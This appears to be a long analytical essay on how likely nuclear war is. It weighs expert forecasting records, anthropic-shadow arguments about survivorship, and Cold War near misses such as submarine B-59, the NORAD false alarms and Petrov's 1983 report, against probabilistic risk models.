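Earlier experts had a worse record on the same subject. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed forecasts from the start of the Cold War onwards and found that most were too pessimistic, and that independent experts made this error more than intelligence agencies did. In 1963 Kennedy predicted 25 or more nuclear states, and sixty years later there were nine. Tetlock's experts may have learned from those mistakes, or they may have been lucky in the period they forecast.

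### Whether the skill carries over to war

The questions about borders show that expertise doesn't always help, even when some of the events happen and others don't. In 1997 Tetlock asked 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions break away, and by 2022 nine of the changes had happened. He counted nine of the participants as experts on the subject. Their average Brier score was 0.097, slightly worse than everyone else's 0.092. The experts had given an average chance of 37% to changes that happened within 25 years, and the others had given 41%. Both groups had given 14% to changes that didn't.

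In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, the political scientist Poast suggests that proliferation is technical enough that outsiders can miss important facts and overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb, while a well-informed reader can understand a border dispute about as well as a specialist. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues add that experts can check whether a country has what it needs to go nuclear, whereas borders change for too many reasons to allow a similar check. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away", and North Korea tested its first weapon nine years later.

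Nuclear war looks more like the border questions. A weapons programme takes years and leaves traces that specialists can read, but a war could grow out of a crisis in days, and knowing about centrifuges would not help anyone predict how two frightened leaders will behave. Forecasts of proliferation and of war were also almost uncorrelated in Tetlock's data, so people seem to have reasoned about them differently. Expertise does not guarantee accuracy in other fields either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found domain experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on 38 questions.

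Poast has a different complaint, that a bare probability leaves out the conditions behind it. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, and Poast concludes that the forecast was "actually quite accurate". That is too generous, because the condition never came about and so the forecast was never tested. But he is right that the reasons matter. Suppose two people gave nuclear war a 20% chance in 1997, one because she expected relations with Russia to collapse within ten years and the other because he expected a computer fault. If they were mistaken, they made different mistakes.

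Even if the experts' skill carried over to war, it would not make the future look safer. They gave an 11% chance of war by 2022 and a 29% chance by 2047. Given that no war had happened by 2022, their averages imply a 20% chance of one in the following 25 years, compared with 15% for the non-experts. The gap is small compared with the disagreement within each group, but the group that scored better on the first 25 years was, if anything, more worried about the next 25.

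## Whether survivors can learn from their survival

People can count 81 years without nuclear war only because they are still alive to count them. Some philosophers and scientists think this undermines the count as evidence of how likely war was. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, anyone who looks back will find that it never happened, however likely it was. On this view, if war over Cuba would have ended humanity, the peaceful outcome is no evidence for Bundy's estimate over Kennedy's.

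The argument comes from work on natural disasters. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) asked how often some cosmic event destroys or sterilises a planet. They think the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years gives "a false sense of security", because observers always find themselves somewhere that has escaped so far. They write that our survival does not even seem to rule out a typical region of space being sterilised every 10,000 years.

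They looked instead at when Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. From this they calculated with 95% confidence that such events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Their limit does not cover man-made disasters such as nuclear annihilation.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) named the problem. The anthropic shadow is the set of past disasters that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers. For example, geologists will never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth in the last million years, but the lack of such a crater does not mean that these asteroids are harmless or extremely rare.

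Their main example is a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves humanity a 10% chance of survival. Imagine 100 worlds like this. In 50 there is no eruption, and in five of the other 50 humanity survives one. So 55 worlds still have people, and only five of those have an eruption in their past. With *P* for the chance of an eruption and *Q* for the chance of surviving it, the frequency that survivors should expect to find is

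PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

The true chance is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows as the event gets deadlier and becomes infinite when nobody can survive. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that when an event would certainly wipe out humanity, estimates of its probability from the historical record deserve "no confidence". They concentrate on natural hazards, but other writers have applied the idea to the Cold War.

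### Two effects that cancel

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but thinks it doesn't solve the problem survivors face. Survivors should expect to find 1/11 if they already know that the true chance is 50%, but real survivors know what they have found and want to work out the true chance.

Thomas argues that two effects cancel, so the true rate of eruptions is probably close to the observed frequency. The first is that long survival is evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. The second is that survivors tend to come from worlds that had few eruptions, so once we know that humanity survived, any given number of past eruptions suggests a true rate higher than the observed one.

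A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose humanity has lived through eleven periods, only one of which had an eruption. The chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11. As before, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all eleven periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
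| One eruption, given survival | 0.39 | 0.099 | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both together | 0.00054 | 0.039 | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

Someone who tossed a coin eleven times and got one head would also have evidence favouring a 1/11 chance of heads over a 1/2 chance by 72 to 1. The 10% chance of surviving an eruption does not change this ratio, because it multiplies both probabilities in the bottom row.

Thomas thinks that Ćirković and colleagues considered only the effect in the middle row. He calls this base-rate neglect, the mistake a doctor makes by reading a test result without asking how common the disease is. The mistake is easy to make even after noticing both effects. A commenter on *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum critique, thought that survivors should lower their estimate of the danger because they survived, and should also think catastrophes more likely than their history suggests.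 Both adjustments are correct, but together they return the estimate to the historical frequency.

If no eruption is survivable, survivors have no eruptions to count, and only the first effect remains. Thomas compares their position to watching a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row. They should be confident that the chance of an eruption is close to zero, though it may well be slightly above zero.

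The same reasoning changes two published estimates. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, and surviving that long is roughly a million times more probable if the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is 1 in 14,000. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall worried that a species might need a very long time to produce anyone able to study its past, in which case our survival so far would be weak evidence about the risk. Thomas replies that if such people take that long to develop, their existence is itself evidence that the risk was low. He also shows that Tegmark and Bostrom's correction for survival discarded some reassuring evidence about cosmic disasters. Using the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang gives a minimum average gap between disasters of about 4.5 billion years, instead of their 2.5 billion.

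### A coin, a dog and a Martian

The shadow is intuitive because it resembles familiar cases of biased sampling. In Thomas's example, Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only fish longer than six inches, so she learns little from her catch about how many small ones are in the pond. Survivors seem to be in the same position, since they could not have observed their own extinction.

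But suppose Sarah knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond. Then the big holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either version, so being unable to observe anything else does not by itself settle what she can learn.

Thomas also gives an example about diet. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat Mediterranean food, he learns almost nothing about the diet from their long lives, because he would have found some centenarians anyway. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young and all had reached 100, he would have learned a lot. Thomas starts with an ordinary coin toss to work out which of these cases is closer to our own survival.

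Jacob tosses a coin many times to estimate its chance of landing heads, and his estimate should end up close to the frequency he observes. Suppose he also has a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads, and it stays silent throughout. Jacob learns nothing more about the coin from the silence, because it suggests only that there were few heads, and he has already counted them.

The next example replaces the coin with Earth's volcanoes and the barking with human extinction. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies Earth's record. She counts the eruptions and sees that none caused human extinction. She would have been there to see one that did, so her evidence has no anthropic shadow, and she should estimate the eruption rate just as Jacob estimates the chance of heads.

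Finally, Jack lives on Earth and has the same records as Jill. He knows that he is Jack and she knows that she is Jill, but they share all other relevant evidence. From the shared evidence alone, each could be either Jack or Jill, and no one else, whatever the true eruption rate. Thomas sees no reason why learning which of the two they are should give either of them evidence about that rate.

This last step seems hard to reject. If Jack and Jill could talk by radio, it would be strange for them to agree on every fact about Earth's history and still disagree about its volcanoes.

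A commenter on the forum post *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* raised a similar case, in which Martian historians ask how Earth avoided blowing itself up. The Martians could not answer that they would not be around to ask if Earth had been destroyed. Another commenter replied that most observers find their own planet intact but would find most other planets destroyed, so the Martians should be more surprised than we are. That reply assumes that nuclear war is likely, which is the question in dispute. A Martian who was unsure of the risk would treat Earth's survival as evidence that it was low, and could tell us so.

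### Who one might have been

The move from Jacob's dog to the Martian is easier to dispute. Extinction, unlike a bark, affects how many people exist, and philosophers disagree about how people should reason when the number of observers is uncertain.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the world will contain 100 people (heads) or 10 (tails), and Jacob does not yet know which person he is. If he first gives heads a 50% chance, learning that he is Jacob favours tails by 10 to 1, because he had a one-in-ten chance of being Jacob in the small world and a one-in-a-hundred chance in the large one. His probability for heads falls to 9%. To give heads 50% after learning who he is, he must have given it 91% before.

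Thomas prefers the view that Jacob's probability should be 50% after he knows who he is. He argues that people should match their beliefs to known chances in normal situations, and not worry much about the bizarre situation of having no idea who they are. Otherwise, anyone who tossed a coin would first have to consider how the result might affect the number of people who ever live. He expects this premise to be controversial.

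Two better-known rules apply to such cases. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, each person reasons as if she were a random member of some group of observers, called the reference class. This leads to the "doomsday argument", that humanity will probably end sooner than we thought, because we are more likely to be among the first 100 billion or so people if there will not be many more. Under the *self-indication assumption*, she first gives each hypothesis extra weight in proportion to the number of observers it implies. This cancels the doomsday argument, but it also favours theories that imply enormous populations before anyone has looked for evidence of them.

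The table shows what these rules imply for the missile crisis if a war would have killed everyone and if, without one, as many people would live after the crisis as had lived before it. "Many worlds" means many copies of the situation, whether on distant planets or in parallel universes, all with the same chance of war.

| Assumption | How far peace favours 1% (Bundy) over 50% (Kennedy's higher figure) |
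|---|---|
| Ordinary calculation, ignoring the shadow | 1.98 to 1 |
| Self-sampling, one world | 1.98 to 1 |
| Self-sampling, many worlds, everyone who ever lives | 1.49 to 1 |
| Self-sampling, many worlds, only people living after the crisis | 1 to 1 |
| Self-indication, many worlds | 1.98 to 1 |

A complete shadow therefore needs three assumptions. There must be many worlds, so that someone survives on either estimate. The reference class must exclude everyone who lived before the crisis, so that everyone in it sees peace. And hypotheses that leave more survivors must get no extra weight. Many physicists take the existence of many worlds seriously, but it is hard to see why the reference class should begin in November 1962, since a historian in 1950 could have asked the same question about nuclear war.

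Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, thinks the anthropic shadow leads us to underestimate the rate of natural catastrophes by a factor of 10 to 100 in most plausible cases. He also thinks a sterilising catastrophe is probably overdue in our world, so a surprisingly small human action could set it off. Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, extends the idea to the near future, because only worlds that survive can remember or simulate their history. His argument relies on a stronger version of the self-sampling assumption, which counts moments of experience instead of people. One commenter's description of Karlin's argument as belief in magic under a new name is too harsh, but anyone who rejects the sampling assumptions has little reason to accept these conclusions.

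### The firing squad

The same problem arises in debates over whether the laws of physics show signs of design. The physical constants seem finely tuned for life, and a common reply is that nobody could have observed constants that make life impossible. Sober, a philosopher of science, compares this case to fishing with a net that can't catch small fish. He treats both as observation selection effects, which are biases that come from how observers get their evidence.

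The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example is the best-known challenge to that reply. A prisoner faces a dozen expert marksmen, they all fire, and he finds himself alive. He could not have found himself dead, but he would be foolish to conclude that his survival needs no explanation. Suppose he had thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance of a plan to spare him, and a 1 in a million chance that the marksmen would all miss if they were trying to kill him. He should now think a plan is about 1,000 times more likely than an accident, and a bystander with the same information would agree. Weisberg argues in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* that there is no observation selection effect in such cases.

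Anyone defending the anthropic shadow has to explain why surviving the Cold War differs from surviving a firing squad. Perhaps the best attempt is to imagine a billion prisoners, each facing a squad that is trying to kill them. About a thousand will survive by luck, and each survivor will be tempted to conclude, wrongly, that the squad meant to spare them.

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, an essay by a philosophy student, applies this reasoning to nuclear war. It compares our escape to tossing ten heads in a row, which is remarkable if one person tosses a coin but not if 10 million people do. If there are many worlds, some will get through the Cold War by luck, and only people in those worlds can sit comfortably and wonder about it.

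Other prisoners make it more likely that somebody survives, but not that this prisoner does. Philosophers call overlooking this difference the inverse gambler's fallacy, after the visitor to a casino who sees a double six and concludes that the dice must have been rolling all night. The thousand lucky survivors would be wrong about the plan, but their inference would still be reasonable if they did not know the squads' orders. A defender can avoid the fallacy by treating the prisoner as a random pick from the survivors alone, but this brings back the disputed assumption about the reference class.

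Survival teaches nothing if the danger is already known. The blogger Dynomight, in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines a dinner party where the guests must each play a game with a revolver. The host then offers each survivor a bet. In one version, a guest who survives can be sure that his revolver is empty, so he is certain to gain $40 and should accept. In the other, he knows from the start that every revolver has bullets in half its chambers. Surviving does not change that, so the bet gives him even odds of gaining $40 or losing $60, and he should refuse.

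Having survived the Cold War, we are like someone who has survived Russian roulette without knowing how many chambers were loaded. If we knew that each crisis had a one-in-three chance of causing war, the absence of war would give us no reason to lower that figure. But Kennedy, Bundy and Dillon disagreed about the risk, so the absence of war is some evidence for the lower estimates.

King makes the point in *Anthropically Blind* with an example about scoring forecasts. A coin is equally likely to be safe, always landing on 0, or dangerous, landing on 1 half the time. Before each toss, a forecaster gives the chance of a 1, and a friend receives a reward that shrinks as the forecaster's Brier score rises. If the coin lands on 1, the forecaster dies, but the friend still gets the reward for that toss.

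After seven 0s in a row, a believer in the shadow thinks she has learned nothing and still forecasts 25%. Ordinary updating gives 1 in 258, because a dangerous coin has only a 1 in 128 chance of landing on 0 seven times in a row. If she plans her forecasts before the game, believing in the shadow lowers her friend's expected score on that toss alone by about 30 points out of a possible 1,000. So a forecaster who wants to be accurate, even when she will not be there to see it, should plan to learn from her survival.

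One commenter objected by describing a game in which the player tosses several coins and dies only if they all land on 1 together. With two coins, a player who has survived many tosses and seen each coin land on 1 separately can still face a one-in-four chance of death on the next toss. King agrees, but says this has nothing to do with death, since the calculation would be the same if two 1s won a diamond. The relevant evidence is that the player has seen each part of the danger happen on its own.

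King concedes a weakness in applying this to the Cold War, because he was born after it and could not have planned his forecasts beforehand. He still thinks it would be very unnatural to suppose that the risk changed when he was born. He would reconsider if people who applied the shadow to car crashes and other personal risks made better decisions than people who didn't, but he knows of nobody who seriously applies it that way.

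### A war with survivors

Even a complete anthropic shadow would hide only disasters that kill everyone, and a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD*, a post on Jeff Kaufman's blog about mutually assured destruction, supposes that a superpower war would have killed billions but left many people alive. Some survivors or their descendants would now be wondering about their history.

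Suppose that there are many worlds and that each of us is a random person living in one of them today. If war has chance *p* and leaves a share *s* of people alive, the share of people who see no war in their past is

(1 − p) / ((1 − p) + ps)

If war and peace are equally likely, 53% of the people alive afterwards, counted across both outcomes, see no war when nine in ten survive a war, and 91% when only one in ten does. The 91% is 10/11, or one minus the 1/11 for supervolcanoes. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* assumes that a war cuts the population by 95%, which raises the share who see no war to 95%. It concludes that past peace can't show whether deterrence works.

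That conclusion depends on giving the same weight to a hypothesis that leaves few people alive as to one that leaves many. Compare a 10% chance of war with a 50% chance, when one in ten would survive. The shares who see no war are 99% and 91%, so peace favours the lower risk by only 1.09 to 1. But the lower risk also leaves more people to do the observing, an average of 91% of the full population against 55%. If each hypothesis gets weight in proportion to its number of people, as the self-indication assumption requires, the calculation for each becomes

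[(1 − p) + ps] × (1 − p) / ((1 − p) + ps) = 1 − p

The number of survivors cancels out, leaving the ordinary probability of peace, so the ratio is again 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 to 1. *Anthropics made easy?* also concludes that surviving the Cold War is evidence it was less dangerous, although its author admits to having realised this only a few months earlier.

Someone who gives no extra weight to hypotheses with more people can still learn a good deal from 81 years without nuclear war. The table below is calculated with the random-person formula without that weighting, assuming a single war after which the population never recovers.

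| Share of people alive after a war | How far the record favours 1% a year over 10% | How far it favours 0.1% a year over 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calculation | 2,250 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 90% | 2,150 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 10% | 450 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 1% | 51 to 1 | 1.0 to 1 |
| None | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Even if a war would kill nine people in ten, the record is still strong evidence against a risk of 10% a year. At that rate, war would be almost certain within 81 years, so nearly everyone alive would be living in its aftermath. Correcting for survivorship matters more when comparing risks of 0.1% and 1% a year, but the record is weak evidence there even without the correction.

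Commenters have suggested ways to make the effective share of survivors smaller. One on *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* argued that only people who can think about these arguments should count, and that a war would destroy university cities first, perhaps cutting the number of scientists to a tenth while halving the rest of the population. With an even chance of war, 91% of the scientists would then see no war in their past, compared with 67% of everyone else. The two groups would draw different conclusions from the same history only because they were counted separately, and this seems a good reason to distrust the method. The essay's author replied that any group one belongs to is a legitimate starting point, but was unsure how to weigh the groups.

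For most of the recorded estimates of nuclear war, the correction is too small to matter. Williams and colleagues asked about a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people, or about one person in 800. Lugar's experts forecast any nuclear attack, and Tetlock's forecast any use of a nuclear weapon in combat. Nearly everyone would survive the smallest events that fit these definitions, so if one had happened, nearly everyone would have been alive to count it when scoring the forecasts.

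### Smaller disasters as a test

Smaller disasters also help estimate the risk of larger ones. If a bomb had destroyed one city, or two countries had fought a limited nuclear war, billions of people would have survived to remember it. Survivor effects therefore can't explain the absence of such events since 1945, so that absence is ordinary evidence about the risk.

*Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* asks why the first two world wars took place if our existence explains the absence of a third. The two wars are consistent with the view that only near-extinctions are underrepresented in survivors' history. But they show that observers can find disasters that killed tens of millions in their past, so the lack of a nuclear one needs an explanation.

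The post also compares nuclear war with King George VI having five siblings. Nobody who knows that he had five could exist in a world where he had six, so one could "explain" the size of his family by one's own knowledge of it. Commenters replied that royal births, unlike nuclear wars, barely change the number of people around to ask questions. The distinction is fair, but it matters only if one accepts the sampling assumptions.

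How much we can learn from the smaller events depends on how often a nuclear war would stay small. Suppose that any use of a nuclear weapon was equally likely to start a war that stopped early or one that killed everyone. A believer in the complete shadow would disregard the absence of fatal wars but would still have to explain the absence of small ones. If countries started nuclear wars at a rate of 10% a year, people who had survived 81 years would have only a 1.3% chance of having seen no small war. At 1% a year, the chance would be 66%. The absence of small wars is therefore 53 times as likely at the lower rate, even if the shadow is complete.

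The test is much weaker if nuclear wars almost always escalate. If only one in 20 stayed small, the ratio would be 1.5 to 1, because survivors would expect to find few small wars at either rate. The argument from the anthropic shadow is therefore strongest for people who think any use of nuclear weapons would almost certainly end humanity. That view is hard to reconcile with cases such as terrorists using a single bomb or two countries with small arsenals fighting a nuclear war.

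## What near misses can show

A near miss is an incident said to have come close to catastrophe without causing it. Countries have avoided even small nuclear wars since 1945, but several times officers have believed that an attack had begun or have prepared to use nuclear weapons themselves. Hellman compares each year without nuclear war to a coin landing tails. He thinks we should also look at how the coin landed, because one that teeters on its edge before falling is more worrying than one that falls flat at once.

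He illustrates this with the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and the fuel caught fire. Concorde's tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who had combined those rates could have seen the danger before the crash. Near misses might reveal the risk of nuclear war in the same way, but only if we know what happened in them and how likely each was to escalate.

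### The submarine and the tactical weapons

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Sherwin (2012), in *One Step from Nuclear War*, writes that the submarine's captain, Valentin Savitsky, loaded this torpedo and came within seconds of launching it, but the witnesses' accounts are less clear.

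Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on board, remembered the danger arising while the submarine was under water. In his account, which Mozgovoi published in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky shouted that they would sink the Americans and die themselves. Savitsky then consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface.

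The National Security Archive (2022) has translated Arkhipov's only known public statement, from 1997, which describes what happened after the submarine surfaced that night. Arkhipov recalled American planes flying 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, firing past the submarine and dazzling the captain with searchlights. He said a captain in that position could have dived at once without finding out whether the planes were really attacking. He used the word "nuclear" only to refer to a journalist's headline.

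Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that Savitsky did call for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but that a signals officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer on B-59, remembered Savitsky getting down to the control room and ordering the crew to prepare the torpedo, according to a Peace News summary of a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy.

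In most of these accounts, Savitsky believed he was under attack and called for the torpedo. They differ on whether the submarine was surfaced or submerged at the time and whether the crew began to obey. Two other officers would have had to confirm an order to launch, according to a news report in the National Security Archive's collection. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) also cites an account in which the submarine was never close to firing.

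There is much less doubt that the Soviet Union had tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, though the counts differ. Sherwin gives 35 short-range Luna weapons, while a history quoted in Stanford University's handout gives 12 Lunas and 36 nuclear cruise missiles. The dispute is over whether the local commander, General Issa Pliyev, would have used them. Moscow had drafted an order permitting him to use them if the Americans invaded and he lost contact with Moscow, but the order received only one of the two signatures it needed. On 22 October Soviet leaders considered giving him permission, then told him not to use any nuclear weapons.

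Pliyev could probably have fired them anyway, since he needed no code from Moscow. His deputies had already shown that they might exceed their orders. On 27 October they shot down an American U-2 spy plane, although he had ordered them not to fire without his command.

### False alarms from 1979 to 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks, showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a phone call woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, who was about to telephone Carter when he learned that it was a false alarm. Some later accounts date the call that woke him to June 1980. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a NORAD computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear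 False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Officers doubted the warning from the beginning because relations with Moscow were fairly calm and the radar stations detected no missiles.

A faulty component in NORAD's computer system then caused three more false warnings within two weeks, which Defense Secretary Harold Brown described to Carter in the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. The second, on 3 June, lasted about half an hour. Bomber crews started their engines and an airborne command post took off over the Pacific. Technicians changed the software to recognise the error if it recurred, but the software did not immediately identify a similar error on 6 June.

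Officials disagreed about how serious this was. According to one official account, published by the National Security Archive, crews often practised starting their engines and "nothing irreversible was done". But Brown told Carter that he considered the situation very serious.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system indicated that one American missile had been launched, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the warning. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack. His report removed one step towards a launch, but it is unclear how many steps were left, so the common description of him as the man who saved the world may overstate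 his role.

That November NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its staff practised requesting and releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet forces raised their alert level around that time. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that Moscow may have feared an attack. The historian Simon Miles, who later studied Eastern bloc archives, argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders never thought one was imminent. If he is right, Able Archer was hardly a near miss.

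### Turning incidents into a probability

Risk analysts estimate how often events that could start a war occur, then multiply by the chance of each further step toward war. Hellman's calculation in a Stanford University handout covers only crises over Cuba.

| Step | Hellman's figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could cause a Cuban crisis | 6% a year | Three events in 50 years |
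| It becomes a major crisis | One in three | One of those three events |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Judgment |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10–50% | Judgment |
| All four steps | 0.02–0.5% a year | Multiplication |

The three events were the deployment of American missiles in Turkey that contributed to the crisis of 1962, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. The exact choice of events matters little. If Hellman had found ten, the first figure would be 20% a year and the second one in ten, but their product would still be 2%, because the first two steps together amount to counting one Cuban crisis in 50 years. Hellman has since combined these steps into a single estimate of how often major crises occur.

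The rest of the answer comes from judgment. For the third step, Hellman started from the opinions of people who took part in the crisis, including Kennedy and Bundy. Because Kennedy's estimate is one of the inputs, the calculation can't be used to check it. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), a news report on the work, also gives 10 to 50% for this step, but in a later chapter Hellman recalls the range as 1 to 50%. Using 1% would lower the bottom of the final range to 0.002% a year.

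The 81 years without nuclear war barely narrow this range, since they favour 0.02% a year over 0.5% by only about 1.5 to 1.

Hellman's judgments about single incidents are just as rough. He puts the chance that B-59 would use its torpedo at around 25%, because one of the two officers wanted to. In 1999 a British general refused an order from his American superior because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops at Pristina airport in Kosovo. Hellman suggests a starting estimate of 50% that another officer would have obeyed, since one of the two generals had thought the risk worth taking. Each estimate rests on two people, a very small sample that was not picked at random.

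Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, study the narrower danger that the United States or Russia will launch missiles because it wrongly believes it is under attack. In their model, a false alarm has to pass through three stages. A routine conference of duty officers comes first, then a conference to assess the threat, and then the president decides whether to launch. They assume Russia's system works in much the same way.

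| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0–6% a year, most likely 2% | Hellman's counts |
| Length of a crisis | 13–30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Alarms that cause a routine conference | 43–255 a year | US data, 1977–1983 |
| Alarms that cause a threat conference | 0 or 2 a year | The same data |
| Chance that a leader launches, in calm times | One in three on average | One case, with no launch |
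| Chance that a leader launches, in a crisis | Anything from 0 to 100% | No cases |

The only case in calm times was in 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin. Laplace's rule, applied to one case without a launch, gives the one in three. For a launch during a crisis, the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) treats every probability as equally likely because nobody has been in that position. This assumption is an honest admission of ignorance, but it puts the average chance that a leader would start a nuclear war by mistake at 50%.

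Barrett and colleagues drew 10,000 random combinations of the inputs. The mean chance of an inadvertent war was 2% a year and the median 0.9%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 7%. Assuming that leaders would never launch by mistake in calm times lowers the mean to 1% and the median to 0.3%, and changes the range to 0.001–5%. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give the ranges more weight than any single figure.

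In this model, the estimated risk depends mainly on how many years have passed without a false alarm reaching the president, so halving the number of false alarms barely changes it. Suppose one country has had two threat conferences a year for 37 years, and none has reached the president. Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 76 chance of doing so, which means an alarm should reach the president in about 2.6% of years. If there had been only one conference a year, the rule would give the next one a 1 in 39 chance, and the annual figure would again be about 2.6%. The figures are so close because each harmless false alarm is evidence both that alarms are common and that officers catch them, and here the two effects almost cancel.

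The model is more useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check a warning, and the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. This comparison also depends on the inputs, but an error that doubled both figures would leave the ratio between them unchanged.

Baum and colleagues describe 14 ways a nuclear war could start and list 60 historical incidents, one of which is the Second World War. They give no probability because that would require knowing how close each incident came to nuclear war, and experts disagree about this. Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, used only two incidents, the missile crisis and Petrov's alarm, and estimated an 11% chance of nuclear war in 40 years. The two incidents were 21 years apart, and this single gap gave him little basis for estimating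 how often such incidents happen.

Judgments of current events can change an estimate even more. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), Hellman wrote that the world had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, but was now playing once for each year the war in Ukraine lasted. If the gun has six chambers, the annual risk of nuclear war rises from about 1.2% to 17%. At the higher rate, the chance of three years without nuclear war would be 58%, so its absence in the first three years of the war in Ukraine is only weak evidence against his estimate.

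### Luck or safeguards

In a 2014 study of close calls published by Chatham House, a British research institute, Patricia Lewis, Benoît Pelopidas and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky, and that individuals sometimes prevented disaster by disobeying protocol. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan had reached a similar view from American records of accidents and false alarms. Bernstein draws on Sagan's work to describe mistakes that no leader controlled during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, such as a test launch of a long-range missile from California.

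The French analyst Bruno Tertrais disagrees. In *"On the brink"—really?* (2017), he examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had nearly always been careful. In his view, an alarm that officers recognised as false shows a safeguard working.

This is partly a disagreement about words. Some people call Petrov's decision luck because they think the system failed and one sensible man rescued it, while others call it a safeguard because they think the Soviet Union put an officer at that desk to make this kind of judgment. Either way, the probability depends on how many other officers would have made the same decision.

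Ten incidents that all ended without war give a partial test. The results below assume that the incidents were independent and that each had the same chance of causing a war.

| Chance of war in each incident | Chance that all ten end without war | Average risk a year, with ten incidents in 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 | 6.2% |
| 10% | 0.35 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.12% |

The record is strong evidence against the most extreme version of the luck theory, in which each incident had a 50% chance of leading to war. It favours a 1% chance over a 50% chance by more than 900 to 1. But it favours 1% over 10% by only 2.6 to 1, and a 10% chance of war in each incident would still be frightening. People who believe the chance was 10% can agree with Tertrais that the safeguards usually worked, since they would have worked nine times in ten.

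The ten peaceful outcomes limit only the average chance of war per incident. If that average was above 26%, the chance of getting through all ten without war would be less than 5%. One incident could still have been extremely dangerous. If B-59 had a 50% chance of starting a war and the other nine incidents had 1% each, the chance that all ten would end peacefully would be 46%. So the outcomes can't settle whether Savitsky nearly started a war, and the only evidence on that is conflicting witness accounts.

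The incidents were not really independent either. The confrontation with B-59 and the shooting down of the U-2 happened on the same day. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace that day, and the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear missiles. If any one of these incidents had started a war, we would not have learned how the others would have ended.

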